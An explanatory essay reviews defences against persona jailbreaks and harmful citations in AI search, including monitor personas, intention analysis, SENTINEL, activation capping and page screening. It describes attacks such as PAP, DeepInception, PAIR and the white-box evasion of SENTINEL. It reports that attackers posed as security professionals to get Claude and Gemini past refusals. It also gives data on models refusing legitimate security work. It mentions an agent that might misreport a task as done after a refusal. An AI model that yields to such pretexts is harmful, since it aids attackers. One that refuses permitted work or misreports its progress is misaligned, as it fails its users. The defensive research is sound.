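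The table shows only refusals. On AdvBench, the undefended personas drew harmful answers only about 5% of the time, so most of the restored refusals probably replaced evasive answers rather than dangerous ones. A more useful test would have been the persona combined with the persuasive rewriting attack PAP, which drew harmful answers about 70% of the time. The attacker in these tests also didn't adapt to the defences. Someone could rerun the persona selection with the warning in place and might find a persona that defeats it.

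### A safety monitor as the persona

A developer can also assign a protective persona. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* tested a "Safety Monitor", a specialist in spotting harmful requests, whether the harm is stated or implied. On JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak prompts, the persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. The figures appear to be for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with an empty system prompt, since the full results list the same 53.2% for that model.

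The test had only 79 prompts, so the gain amounts to 14 more refusals. A description of about 150 tokens produced that gain. A version with little more than "You are a safety monitor" produced half as much.

Other models responded differently. Switching from the default setup to a matching expert persona raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on JailbreakBench from 19.0% to 29.1%, but Mistral-7B's stayed at 68.4%. Two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 refused almost nothing with or without a persona. The researchers think this training had erased the models' safety behaviour, leaving nothing for a persona to strengthen.

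The effect on accuracy is less clear than the paper's title suggests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, expert personas such as mathematicians and writers lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% in their shortest form and to 66.3% in their longest. The paper gives no separate MMLU score for the safety monitor, only an average over all twelve personas in the study, including that one. The average was 66.9% for Qwen, compared with 71.7% with no persona, and 49.1% for Llama, compared with 68.4%. A long safety persona probably lowers accuracy somewhat too, and the longer versions improve safety most.

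PRISM, the method the paper proposes, is meant to avoid this trade-off. The model writes its own practice questions and answers each one with and without a persona. It then compares the two answers in both orders, and the persona's answer wins only if the model picks it both times. The winning answers train a small add-on to the model, and a gate learns which questions should use it. On Qwen, the gate sent about 6% of MMLU questions to the add-on but 73% to 78% of the safety prompts.

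PRISM left Qwen's MMLU accuracy unchanged and raised its refusal rate on JailbreakBench from 55.7% to 62.0%. The plain persona had raised that rate to 69.6%, so PRISM achieved less than half of the plain persona's safety gain. On Llama, PRISM produced no safety gain.

These results count refusals of harmful prompts, usually as judged by the model under test. The paper did not measure whether the safety monitor also refuses more harmless requests. The monitor's instructions say to avoid unnecessary refusals, but the model may not follow them.

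### Working out what the user wants

In intention analysis, the model identifies the purpose of a prompt before responding to it. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-step method. The model first states the essential intention of the prompt, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. It then receives an instruction to answer with that intention in mind and to follow its safety policy strictly. The original prompt stays in the conversation, so the persona can still influence the final answer.

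The researchers tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 against several kinds of jailbreak. For comparison, they also tried a simple prompt check, in which the model only judges whether the prompt is harmful. The most relevant results here are for the "Do Anything Now" collection, which includes many role-play prompts. These are the shares of 1,560 prompts that drew a harmful answer:

| Model | No defence | Prompt check | Intention analysis |
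|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 60.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 53.1% | 30.3% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 48.4% | 19.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 7.5% | 0.1% |

Intention analysis lowered the attack success rate by an average of 48.2 percentage points across all the attacks and models. But for every collection except this one, the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The persona experiments showed that such an answer can still be useless to an attacker, so the average probably overstates the harm prevented.

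Zhang, Ding and colleagues also examined attention scores, which indicate how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. They conclude that the method works by making the model less likely to follow the jailbreak's instructions, which fits the competing-objectives explanation.

The method has modest drawbacks. It increased GPT-3.5's time per prompt from 6.1 to 8.3 seconds. The paper describes helpfulness as intact, but in a comparison of answers to ordinary requests, Llama 3's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek's from 86.4% to 78.6%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only about one point, so the loss was mainly in open-ended answers.

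Intention analysis works best when the prompt contains the harmful request, even if other text surrounds it. A "Do Anything Now" prompt may contain pages of rules, but it also includes the forbidden question, which a model will find when it summarises the prompt.

In the harassment example, the model could summarise the intention in two ways. "The user wants pages that harass this minority" leaves out the role and would probably lead to a refusal, even for a genuine lawyer. "The user wants evidence for a harassment claim" keeps the stated purpose, but the model would then also answer a harasser posing as a lawyer. The second summary is more faithful to the prompt, so a model that summarises well should prefer it. Better intent recognition can't solve this, because the prompt doesn't show whether the user is a lawyer or a harasser.

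### Checking the prompt and the answer

A developer can instead use a separate classifier to label text as safe or harmful. An input classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. Neither depends on the model staying in its default character, so a persona that changes the model's behaviour doesn't automatically disable them.

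Input classifiers can still misclassify prompts. The prompt check in the table is a crude one, and it let through far more attacks than intention analysis did. On some models it had no effect against DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. That attack succeeded against Vicuna-13B 98.8% of the time both with and without the check, although the same check stopped it entirely on Llama 2. *Safety-Flag* and *GLiGuard* reported misses by dedicated classifiers too.

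Search creates a further difficulty, because the harmful material may be on the cited page and not in the user's query or the model's answer. Toxicity detectors passed most of the optimised queries in CREST-Search, so a similar input classifier would have passed them too. An output classifier would have done little better, because usually only the cited page was flagged.

A stricter threshold would catch more of these queries but also block more legitimate legal and security work, where harm-related terms are normal.

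### Reading intent from an unfinished answer

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues), published in October 2026, describes SENTINEL, a defence that looks at the prompt and the answer together. It is based on the observation that an answer tends to follow the user's real aim, however elaborate the disguise. If a prompt asks for a poem in order to get bomb-making instructions, the poem will contain the instructions. SENTINEL looks for the parts of the prompt that match what the model has begun to write, and judges those parts without most of the surrounding story.

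It first cuts both texts into short overlapping windows of consecutive tokens and represents the meaning of each window as a list of numbers. It then gives the prompt windows weights p and the answer windows weights q, each set adding up to one, and chooses the weights that minimise:

pᵀAq − α(pᵀBp + qᵀCq)

A contains the distances in meaning between prompt windows and answer windows, so the first term is small when the heavily weighted parts of the two texts resemble each other. B contains the distances among the prompt windows, and C contains those among the answer windows. Subtracting them rewards a varied selection and keeps the system from putting all the weight on one phrase. The number α sets the balance between similarity and variety.

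SENTINEL extracts the highest-weighted tokens at several cut-offs and measures how strongly each extract activates the model's refusal direction. If the average activation is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, it stops the answer and adds a refusal. This threshold should leave about 97.5% of harmless prompts unaffected. The system repeats the check at intervals while the model writes, which adds less than 10% to the running time.

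This makes sense if a story makes the whole prompt look harmless to the model, because removing the story may let the model recognise the request as harmful. In the tests, extracts from jailbreaks mostly produced activations like those of openly harmful prompts, even when the full jailbreaks had not.

The researchers tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on HarmBench, using 300 cases for each attack. They also tested two retraining methods. Circuit breakers push activations associated with harmful output in a different direction. Latent adversarial training searches for internal changes that would make the model misbehave and trains it to resist them. The table gives harmful-answer rates for GPTFuzzer, whose prompts include complex role-play, and for PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a request. The last column covers OR-Bench questions that sound harmful but are safe.

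| Model and defence | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | False refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 16.3% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1.0% | 5.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 1.0% | 6.0% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SENTINEL | 1.7% | 1.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 90.3% | 67.0% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 3.7% | 16.3% | 67.9% |
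| Mistral 7B, SENTINEL | 2.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% |

All three defences stopped most of the attacks, including the role-play ones, but they also made the models refuse many more harmless questions. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe SENTINEL's rate of false refusals as low, which is fair compared with the other two, but Llama 3 still refused four times as many borderline questions as it did undefended. On everyday requests, the rate rose only from 0.8% to 3.1%. Professional requests about harassment or malware are more like the borderline questions, so the borderline results are probably a better guide to what a lawyer or analyst would experience. Across the four models, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 0.5 to 3 points.

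SENTINEL's extraction step also worked worst on role-play. The researchers measured how reliably it ranked the words of the original request above the rest of the prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score approached 1 for two other attacks, but for GPTFuzzer it was only about 0.9 on Llama 2 and 0.75 on Vicuna. Vicuna's responses often described the character it was playing instead of addressing the request, so the matching picked out the character too. Chen, Wang and colleagues say the defence still worked because those characters, such as an evil doctor or a would-be dictator, were harmful in themselves. A professional persona such as a legal adviser isn't harmful in itself, so the same mistake could leave SENTINEL with an innocuous extract.

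The researchers also gave an attacker full access to Vicuna's internals. The attacker could hide the intent from SENTINEL, but the answers then tended to drift off topic or turn into gibberish. Forcing the answers to stay on topic exposed the intent again. Attacks succeeded between 3.0% and 6.7% of the time.

A search-enabled model may let the attacker avoid this dilemma, because its answer can discuss a legal claim in neutral language and deliver the harmful material through a link. The prompt and the answer would match closely, but the subject they share would be the evidence needed for a harassment case. This is a prediction, since Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test answers with citations.

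### Keeping the model in its default character

If a persona works by moving the model away from its usual character, a developer could limit how far it can move. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which uses the Assistant axis, their measure of how close a model is to its default behaviour. With v as the direction of the axis, scaled to length one, and τ as the lowest permitted value, the method changes an activation x to:

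x′ = x − min(x · v − τ, 0) v

If x's component along the axis is already at least τ, the minimum is zero and x doesn't change. If τ is 5 and the component is only 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2v and raises the component to 5. The parts of x perpendicular to the axis stay the same. An ordinary steering method shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the model has drifted.

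To choose τ, the researchers measured 912,000 answers from the default character and from hundreds of roles, and set the limit at the 25th percentile. They applied this limit at once to 8 neighbouring layers of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 persona jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Performance held up on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly.

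That is a better trade-off than most of the alternatives, but many attacks still got through. These jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without capping, so a 60% reduction would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers also picked the best of many settings using these same jailbreaks and ability tests, so results on new prompts might be somewhat worse.

Capping would probably do little against a professional persona, because lawyers and analysts already sit near the Assistant end of the axis, and the formula changes a model's activations only when they fall below τ. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended strongly on the user's latest message, and that clearly defined tasks, technical questions and practical how-to requests kept it close to its default. A request to collect ten exhibits is a clearly defined task, so it would probably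 keep the model there too. Capping also wouldn't directly counter the compliant direction that Zhong and Li found, since that direction is nearly perpendicular to the axis.

Capping is therefore useful for the narrower purpose of stopping the model from adopting a persona such as a demon or a propagandist, without teaching it to distrust professions. But capping requires access to the model's activations, so a company that builds a legal research tool on somebody else's closed model can't add it.

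### Training models that search

Few of these defences have been tested on models that read documents before answering. This is a serious gap, because An and colleagues found that even harmless Wikipedia paragraphs made most of the models they tested less safe. A defence that works in a plain conversation may weaken when the model is given five relevant pages and told to summarise them.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, who had found search agents less safe than ordinary models, also trained agents to be safer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those that earn a high reward. One part of the reward depended on whether the final answer was safe and useful. Another part penalised unsafe search queries and rewarded safe ones. They report that this training cut harmful output by more than 70% across three sets of harmful requests, while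 the agent answered ordinary questions as well as one trained for usefulness alone.

Judging the model's search queries is a promising way to handle professional framings. If the model leaves out the lawyer persona when it writes its query, q′, the judge sees something close to the request the user was trying to hide. A harmful query is also penalized before the search returns any harmful page, so the model can learn to stop or to search for something else, such as court rulings in similar cases.

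But a judge that reads only q′ can't distinguish a lawyer with a genuine reason from a harasser with an excuse, so it would have to treat both the same way. The reported reduction also concerns response risk, which is the risk in what the agents wrote. An agent could learn to write safer summaries and still link to the same pages.

In CREST-Search, Chen, Ou and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, fine-tuning search models on adversarial queries like the ones they collected, but they did not test it. Their queries are unusually relevant training material because each had already worked against a commercial model. A model trained to refuse them might learn to recognise the strategies behind them, but it might equally learn to treat legal roles and security vocabulary as warning signs. The only way to find out would be to test it on matching requests from people with a legitimate need.

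Some of the labels could also be wrong, because the detectors that selected those queries sometimes flag pages that only report or condemn abuse. Some of the queries may therefore have led to news stories or court judgments. Fine-tuning on them without human review could teach a model to avoid such pages as well as harmful ones.

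## Can harmful pages be screened out before they are cited?

A defence that inspects the prompt has to decide whether the lawyer is genuine, which the prompt can't reveal. Page screening avoids the problem by judging the page instead of the person asking. A screen checks a web address, the page's content or both before the model may read or cite the page. Let s(d) be 1 if the screen rejects page d and 0 if it accepts it. The model then works from a smaller set of pages, D′:

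D′ = {d ∈ D : s(d) = 0}

M(q, D′) → r

The query q still affects which pages the search returns, but s(d) doesn't depend on q, so telling the model to act as a legal adviser can't change the verdict on the forum thread. For the same reason, the screen can't make an exception for a real lawyer.

A product can screen web addresses when the search returns them, pages before the model reads them, citations as the model chooses them, or the finished answer. Later checks usually cover fewer pages, but by then a harmful page may already have influenced the answer.

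### Checking the address

The quickest check looks up each address in a database of known malicious sites, without opening the page. These databases go out of date quickly. Luo and colleagues started with roughly 24,000 listed addresses. Only 791 remained after they removed sites that no longer loaded or had no valid security certificate, and links to cloud storage, link shorteners and domain marketplaces. The people behind a dead site can put the same page up at a new address, which no database will list until someone reports it.

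A classifier can assess a web address that nobody has reported. Luo and colleagues trained one on 5,000 phishing addresses and 5,000 legitimate ones, using 15 features such as the length of the address and the age of the domain. They tested it on 204 links from AI search answers, 83 of which were malicious. It flagged all 83, but it also flagged 83 of the 121 clean links, so a product that removed every flagged link would lose more than two-thirds of its clean links.

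Small differences in how a web address is written can also affect whether a model opens it. Kimi refused to open some addresses but opened them when Luo and colleagues wrote them slightly differently.

Neither kind of check suits the forum thread. You can't tell much about any one thread from the forum's address, and blocking the whole forum would remove many harmless discussions. Luo and colleagues excluded comparable cases from their test set, where an attacker had created a harmful section on a site whose main domain was harmless. Their results therefore don't show how well an address check handles a harmful page on a respectable site.

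### Checking the page before the model reads it

A filter that reads each page can catch harmful material even when the address is unfamiliar or respectable. Dong and colleagues tested such a filter in SafeSearch, which adds one unreliable page to a set of genuine search results. GPT-4.1-mini examined the results and removed those it judged unreliable before passing the rest to the search agent. The filter caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the failure rates of two agents.

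Filtering still left half of the failures. Without a filter, all 17 models in the simplest design failed an average of 63.1% of tests, so halving that rate would still leave failures in almost a third of them.

Dong and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, a reminder in the agent's prompt that some websites may be unreliable, and found it largely ineffective. GPT-4.1-mini could identify some bad pages when that was its only task, but it often relied on such pages when answering a question, even with the reminder. This favours screening pages in a separate step over telling the agent to be careful.

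The filter might do worse against a determined attacker. Dong and colleagues reviewed its reasoning and found that it mostly caught pages with few features meant to make them look trustworthy. They hadn't designed the test pages to be hard to detect.

An openly abusive forum thread should be easier to recognise than subtle misinformation if the filter screens for abuse. A filter that screens for unreliable pages might let it through, because the thread is an authentic record of what people posted.

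Screening pages before the model cites them can require many checks. The simplest SafeSearch design retrieves five pages per question. The deep-research design allows three rounds of two searches, which could retrieve 30 pages if each search returns five, and the model may cite only a few of them.

The screen also needs to check as much of the page as the user will read. SafeSearch limited each page to 2,000 tokens. A screen with the same limit could pass a long thread because its opening posts were mild, even though the link would take the user to the whole thread.

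### Checking what the model cites

*When Search Goes Wrong*, a 2026 version of the CREST-Search study, proposes checking a page's address and content before the model cites it. The researchers expect that analysing whole pages in real time would slow answers and could annoy users, so they call for lightweight filters. They didn't test the proposal, so they give no figures for the delay or for how much citation risk would remain.

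The proposal fits the results, since the cited page was the only harmful part in about three-quarters of the detected cases. But a fair test would need different detectors for screening pages and for measuring the outcome. If the same detectors did both, the screen would remove every page they could flag, and the measured citation risk would fall close to zero no matter how many harmful pages they missed.

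The model's own judgement is another safeguard at this stage. Dong and colleagues examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning from 842 SafeSearch runs. The model failed in 15% of runs where it discussed whether its sources were credible and in 35% of runs where it didn't. However, it failed about as often when it had cautioned against the unreliable page in its reasoning (19%) as when it hadn't (14%).

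These correlations suggest that a model can notice a bad page and still use it, but they don't show that discussing credibility prevented failures.

### Checking the finished answer

Luo and colleagues built a defence that works on the finished answer, so it doesn't require the search company's cooperation. An agent based on GPT-4.1 alternates between reasoning and using two tools until it has enough information to write a reply. One tool reviews the text for phishing, malware, scams, spam, fake news and illegal content, and the other checks the links. The agent is meant to keep as much of the original answer as possible while adding warnings or safer alternatives.

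The researchers tried three link checkers: the address classifier, PhishLLM and HtmlLLM. PhishLLM, an existing phishing detector, uses a language model to work out which brand a page claims to represent and whether it asks for login details. HtmlLLM, which Luo and colleagues developed, has GPT-4.1 read the page's address and code together.

They tested the agent on 46 answers that cited a malicious site without a warning, and counted it as a success if the answer gained one. They also tested the link checkers separately on the 204 links:

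| Defence | Answers that gained a warning | Malicious links caught | Clean links wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text review alone | 17 of 46 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Agent with PhishLLM | 12 of 46 | 2 of 83 | 7 of 121 |
| Agent with address classifier | 46 of 46 | 83 of 83 | 83 of 121 |
| Agent with HtmlLLM | 36 of 46 | 67 of 83 | 13 of 121 |

HtmlLLM offered the best balance, adding warnings to 78.3% of the answers while wrongly flagging far fewer clean links than the address classifier. Luo and colleagues suggest that PhishLLM did badly because about half of the malicious links weren't phishing sites. That can't be the whole explanation, because PhishLLM caught at most two of the roughly 42 phishing links.

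The agent with PhishLLM also did slightly worse than the text review alone. The detector may have led the agent to treat malicious links as safe, although a difference of five answers could be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues report in their abstract that their defence reduces the available information by about 10.7%. This figure matches the share of clean links that HtmlLLM wrongly flagged (13 of 121), so it probably doesn't measure how many facts disappeared from the answers. If the agent only adds a warning to a clean link, the reader can still open it. The researchers didn't run the agent on answers whose links were all clean, so it's unclear how often it would add needless warnings in everyday use.

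A professional framing could also affect this defence. HtmlLLM receives only the address and the page, but the agent that acts on its verdict also receives the user's query. Withholding the query from the agent would prevent this, but might make it harder for the agent to suggest a suitable alternative.

The defence would also need changes to deal with the harassment example. HtmlLLM checks pages for deception. Its instructions are not to flag a forum or a page about a sensitive topic unless it is clearly meant to deceive, so it would probably accept the thread. The text review does cover hate speech, but the text it receives would be a sober legal memo.

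### False alarms and missed pages

A low error rate per page can produce a much higher error rate per answer. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 2% of clean pages and removes their links. If an answer cites eight clean pages and the errors are independent, the chance that it loses at least one link is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁸ ≈ 0.149

About 14.9% of clean answers would therefore lose a link. At HtmlLLM's false-alarm rate of 10.7%, the figure would be about 60%.

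The errors probably aren't independent, because the pages cited in an answer tend to share a topic. Fewer answers would therefore lose a link, but each affected answer would lose more links. Many of these answers would probably be about subjects such as harassment law, since moderation tools have trouble distinguishing abuse from reports of it.

Harmful pages are rare in ordinary searches, which can make a screen look better than it is. If 1% of pages are harmful, a screen that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of clean pages would, out of 10,000 pages, catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 198 clean ones. About 71% of the pages it flagged would be clean.

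One harmful page in five would get through the screening. Only 20 of the 9,722 pages that passed would be harmful, or about 0.2%, but this figure is less informative because 99% of the pages were clean before any screening.

The test by Luo and colleagues had the opposite problem, because 41% of its links were malicious. That helps explain why 84% of HtmlLLM's alarms were correct. If only 1% of the links were malicious and its error rates stayed the same, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

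Someone who disguises a request is also trying to make harmful pages less rare. If their search returns three harmful pages and the screen misses each one 20% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

If the screen caught only 44.2% of harmful pages, as the SafeSearch filter did with unreliable ones, the chance would rise to about 91%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, though similar pages might pass or fail together. But the user can also reword the request and search again.

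### Pages that change or hide their content

A screen can check only the version of a page it receives, and the user may see a different one. The owner may replace the content after the check, or people may add abusive posts to a thread that was harmless at the time. Some sites also detect automated visitors and show them a harmless version.

A product may also check a stored copy that no longer matches the live page. Luo and colleagues infer that some products keep stored copies, because those products linked to pages that they later described as inaccessible.

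Checking the page again when the user clicks the link would catch many changes. Loading it the way an ordinary browser does would make it harder for the site to identify the checker. Both measures would take time. SafeSearch did not test either of them, and neither did Luo and colleagues with their defence.

A product could instead link to the saved copy that its screen approved. That would suit the lawyer, who needs a dated record. But if the screen had missed abuse in the copy, the provider itself would be hosting it.

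### What search products do

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these checks a commercial product uses. Dong and colleagues excluded proprietary search agents because their method requires control of the search tool. They note that most vendors of deep-research systems conceal how those systems work, and they say OpenAI's safety testing of its deep-research system relies on experts who look for risks manually.

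Dong and colleagues also note that Google has invested heavily in securing its search service, and warn that agents using other services might face greater threats. They tested only Google results, so they couldn't compare it with other services.

Some products may check a specific link when a user asks about it but not when they first list it. When Luo and colleagues asked about malicious links that the products had already supplied, Grok didn't open 14 of 105, Kimi 10 of 74 and Doubao 9 of 51. Some of the sites had gone offline, but in other cases the product refused to open the site or responded that it was inaccessible.

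In their conference slides, Luo and colleagues describe the products as safer now, but also report that their fake programming documentation could still deceive OpenAI's o3-mini when it used search.

Screening is easier for a law firm whose tool searches only its own document collection, because the firm can check each document once and delete the bad ones. A tool that searches the open web has to screen pages as they appear in results that another company selects and ranks.

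### Removing the link, warning or describing the page

Once a screen has found a harmful page, the product still needs a rule for handling it. Removing the link does the most to hinder a harasser, but it also withholds the page from a lawyer who needs it as evidence. If the answer doesn't mention the removal, the lawyer may conclude that no such evidence exists.

A warning preserves the exhibit and prepares a colleague who opens the links later, but it does nothing to stop the harasser.

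Adding warnings also wouldn't lower the citation risk that CREST-Search measures, and Luo and colleagues didn't test whether readers heed warnings.

The product could also describe the page without linking to it, for instance by saying that a public forum contains several months of abuse against the group. That could help the lawyer decide whether to pursue the claim, but a court would need the posts themselves. If the answer named the forum and quoted a distinctive phrase, the lawyer could find the thread, but so could the harasser. Leaving out the link would still prevent accidental clicks and make the harasser do a little more work.

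Security analysts write the addresses of malicious sites in a form that nobody can click by accident. This keeps the evidence and protects the reader, who is usually the person at risk from a phishing page. It would do much less to protect the targets of the harassment thread, because the harasser could copy the address into a browser. Warnings and unclickable addresses are therefore probably a better default for phishing and malware than for pages that target other people. The case for removing the link is stronger for those pages, even though an honest lawyer would then have to find the exhibit some other way.

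## How should a system treat a professional role it cannot verify?

If a product could verify who was asking, it could show the forum thread to the lawyer and withhold it from the harasser. Usually the user's claim is the only evidence. Since late 2025, Anthropic and Google have published cases in which attackers posed as security professionals or students. But real security staff and students make the same claims, and models often refuse their requests too.

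### Attackers who posed as professionals

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to cooperate.

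The group also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and it hid the overall plan from Claude. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to the same tasks without the claimed job, so the claimed job may have mattered less than splitting up the work.

A case involving Google's Gemini comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that was already compromised. Gemini responded that a detailed answer wouldn't be safe. The attacker then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a security competition, and Gemini supplied information that could help exploit the system. Google says the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks.

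In this single exchange, the attacker reworded the request as well as adding the role, so it's weak evidence that the role made the difference. It does suggest that the attacker thought the role helped, since people don't usually keep using a pretext for weeks if they think it's useless. The same report describes an Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, that ran into Gemini's safeguards while developing malware and then posed as a student with a final project or as someone writing a paper.

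Other attackers assigned the profession to the model. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT31, a group based in China, gave Gemini the persona of a cybersecurity expert. In one case the group also claimed to be a security researcher trying out a tool, and wanted Gemini to analyse ways of attacking specific targets in the United States. The tracker's May edition (2026) reports that UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while the group looked for flaws in router software.

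Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking", but an attacker might also assign an expert persona to get better answers, as many ordinary users do. Attackers in the group's report experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities that helps a model analyse code more like an expert. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), someone drafting a proposal for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. That persona was clearly meant to get better answers, but the same person had also posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, which looks more like a disguise.

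None of these cases depended on the model citing a harmful page. GTG-1002 used browser automation to examine its targets' systems. Attackers also used models to search for public information about people and organisations, but the danger lay in how they used that information. The cases confirm that attackers try professional framings on real products, but they add nothing to the laboratory evidence on whether those framings lead models to cite harmful websites.

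They also can't show how common the tactic is, because developers can describe only the attackers they caught. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical of misuse.

### The people they imitate

Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the capture-the-flag prompts would have been benign if a real competitor had sent them. In the study of false refusals discussed earlier, Campbell and colleagues collected their prompts from real competitors in a security contest, so every refusal in their data went to someone the attacker might have imitated.

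The models most often refused to help with the work that matters most for defence. Campbell and colleagues found that they refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a computer to resist attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities. They refused no requests about analysing logs, where attack and defence share much less vocabulary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

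These rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method found refusals in 50%, but three of the researchers labelled the same answers by hand and found them in only 35%. The error may not be the same size in the full data, though. The overall refusal rate was only 12.2%, so the sample must have contained far more refusals than usual.

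Prompts that stated a defensive role or authorisation drew more refusals than the rest, but Campbell and colleagues measured such statements loosely. Their keyword list includes "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized", but also "our network" and "competition", which people use without meaning to justify anything. The rewording test, in which refusals fell after the researchers removed the statement, has a similar weakness. In the published example, the reworded prompt no longer mentions a competition but still presents the task as part of a "cybersecurity challenge". This still states a purpose, so the test compares one description of the context with another.

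Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons authorisation might backfire. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be authorised. The misuse reports make the second explanation more plausible, because attackers do make such claims.

A user's statement of authorisation explains only a small part of why models refuse requests. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827. One that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572. If models learned to disregard the statement, they would probably still refuse most of the same requests because of their subject.

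Kucherenko and colleagues found that lawyers have a similar problem. But their study covered only small models, and Campbell's models dated from 2024, so neither study shows how the strongest current models respond.

An honest professional can often get around a refusal by rewording the request or doing the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders. If a security agent asks a model for help during a break-in and is refused, the agent may leave the system exposed and still report that the job is done. The agent's standing instructions would probably include a claim of authorisation, which might make a refusal more likely.

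Attackers may be able to get around refusals more easily than defenders can. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists in regions Anthropic doesn't serve covert access to Claude. The platform's developer set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to another company's model instead. A refusal still delays an attacker, and the other model may be worse, but a defender whose employer has approved only one product can't switch as easily.

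### What a stated role does to the odds

Most people who state a professional role may be honest, even if attackers are more likely than honest users to state one. As an invented example, suppose a system receives 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 50 of them malicious. The user states a professional role in 40 of the malicious requests and in 995 of the 9,950 legitimate ones.

| | States a role | States no role | All requests |
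|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
| Share that is malicious | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The probability that a request is malicious, given that it states a role, is:

P(malicious | role) = 40 / (40 + 995) ≈ 0.039

In this example, 80% of malicious users and 10% of legitimate users state a role, so a stated role multiplies the odds of malice by eight, from 1:199 to about 1:25. The probability of malice rises from 0.5% to 3.9%, but 96% of the people who state a role are still legitimate.

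If the system refused everyone who stated a role, it would stop 40 of the 50 malicious requests and turn away 995 honest users, about 25 for each attacker stopped. It would also stop fewer attackers once they noticed the rule, because they could leave out the role and look like the 8,955 honest users who don't state one.

Trusting the role would be worse, because a system that relaxed its rules for anyone who claimed a profession would relax them for four in five attackers but only one in ten honest users.

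The result depends on where the system is used and on the subject of the request. In a research tool sold to law firms, perhaps 80% of honest users would mention legal work too, so the role would carry no information and the chance of malice would stay at 0.5% whether or not someone stated it. For a subject where 10% of requests are malicious, a stated role would raise the chance to about 47% if users still stated roles at the rates in the table.

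The misuse reports don't show these proportions because they cover only attackers whom a developer caught, and the pretext may have helped others escape notice. A developer could estimate the proportions from its own traffic, but people would need to decide which requests were malicious without using the stated role as evidence, since that would make the estimate circular.

### Ignoring the role

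One policy is to judge the request as if it mentioned no role. This gives attackers no reason to invent a job and spares an honest lawyer extra suspicion. It also fits with page screening, which already ignores the role.

A system that ignored the stated role entirely would give worse answers, because some requests make sense only in a professional context. A lawyer preparing a harassment claim over an online thread needs to know about preserving dated copies, while a member of the group it targets might need advice on reporting it. The system can use the stated role to decide what to include in its answer without using it to decide whether to answer. If the user is actually a harasser who lied about being a lawyer, they get only advice about preserving evidence.

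That separation is harder to maintain when the lawyer specifically asks for the abusive page, because the role then affects which link the user gets.

A system that ignores the role can still consider everything else about the user. GTG-1002's tasks looked harmless individually, but according to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. TEMP.Zagros exposed itself when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the campaign.

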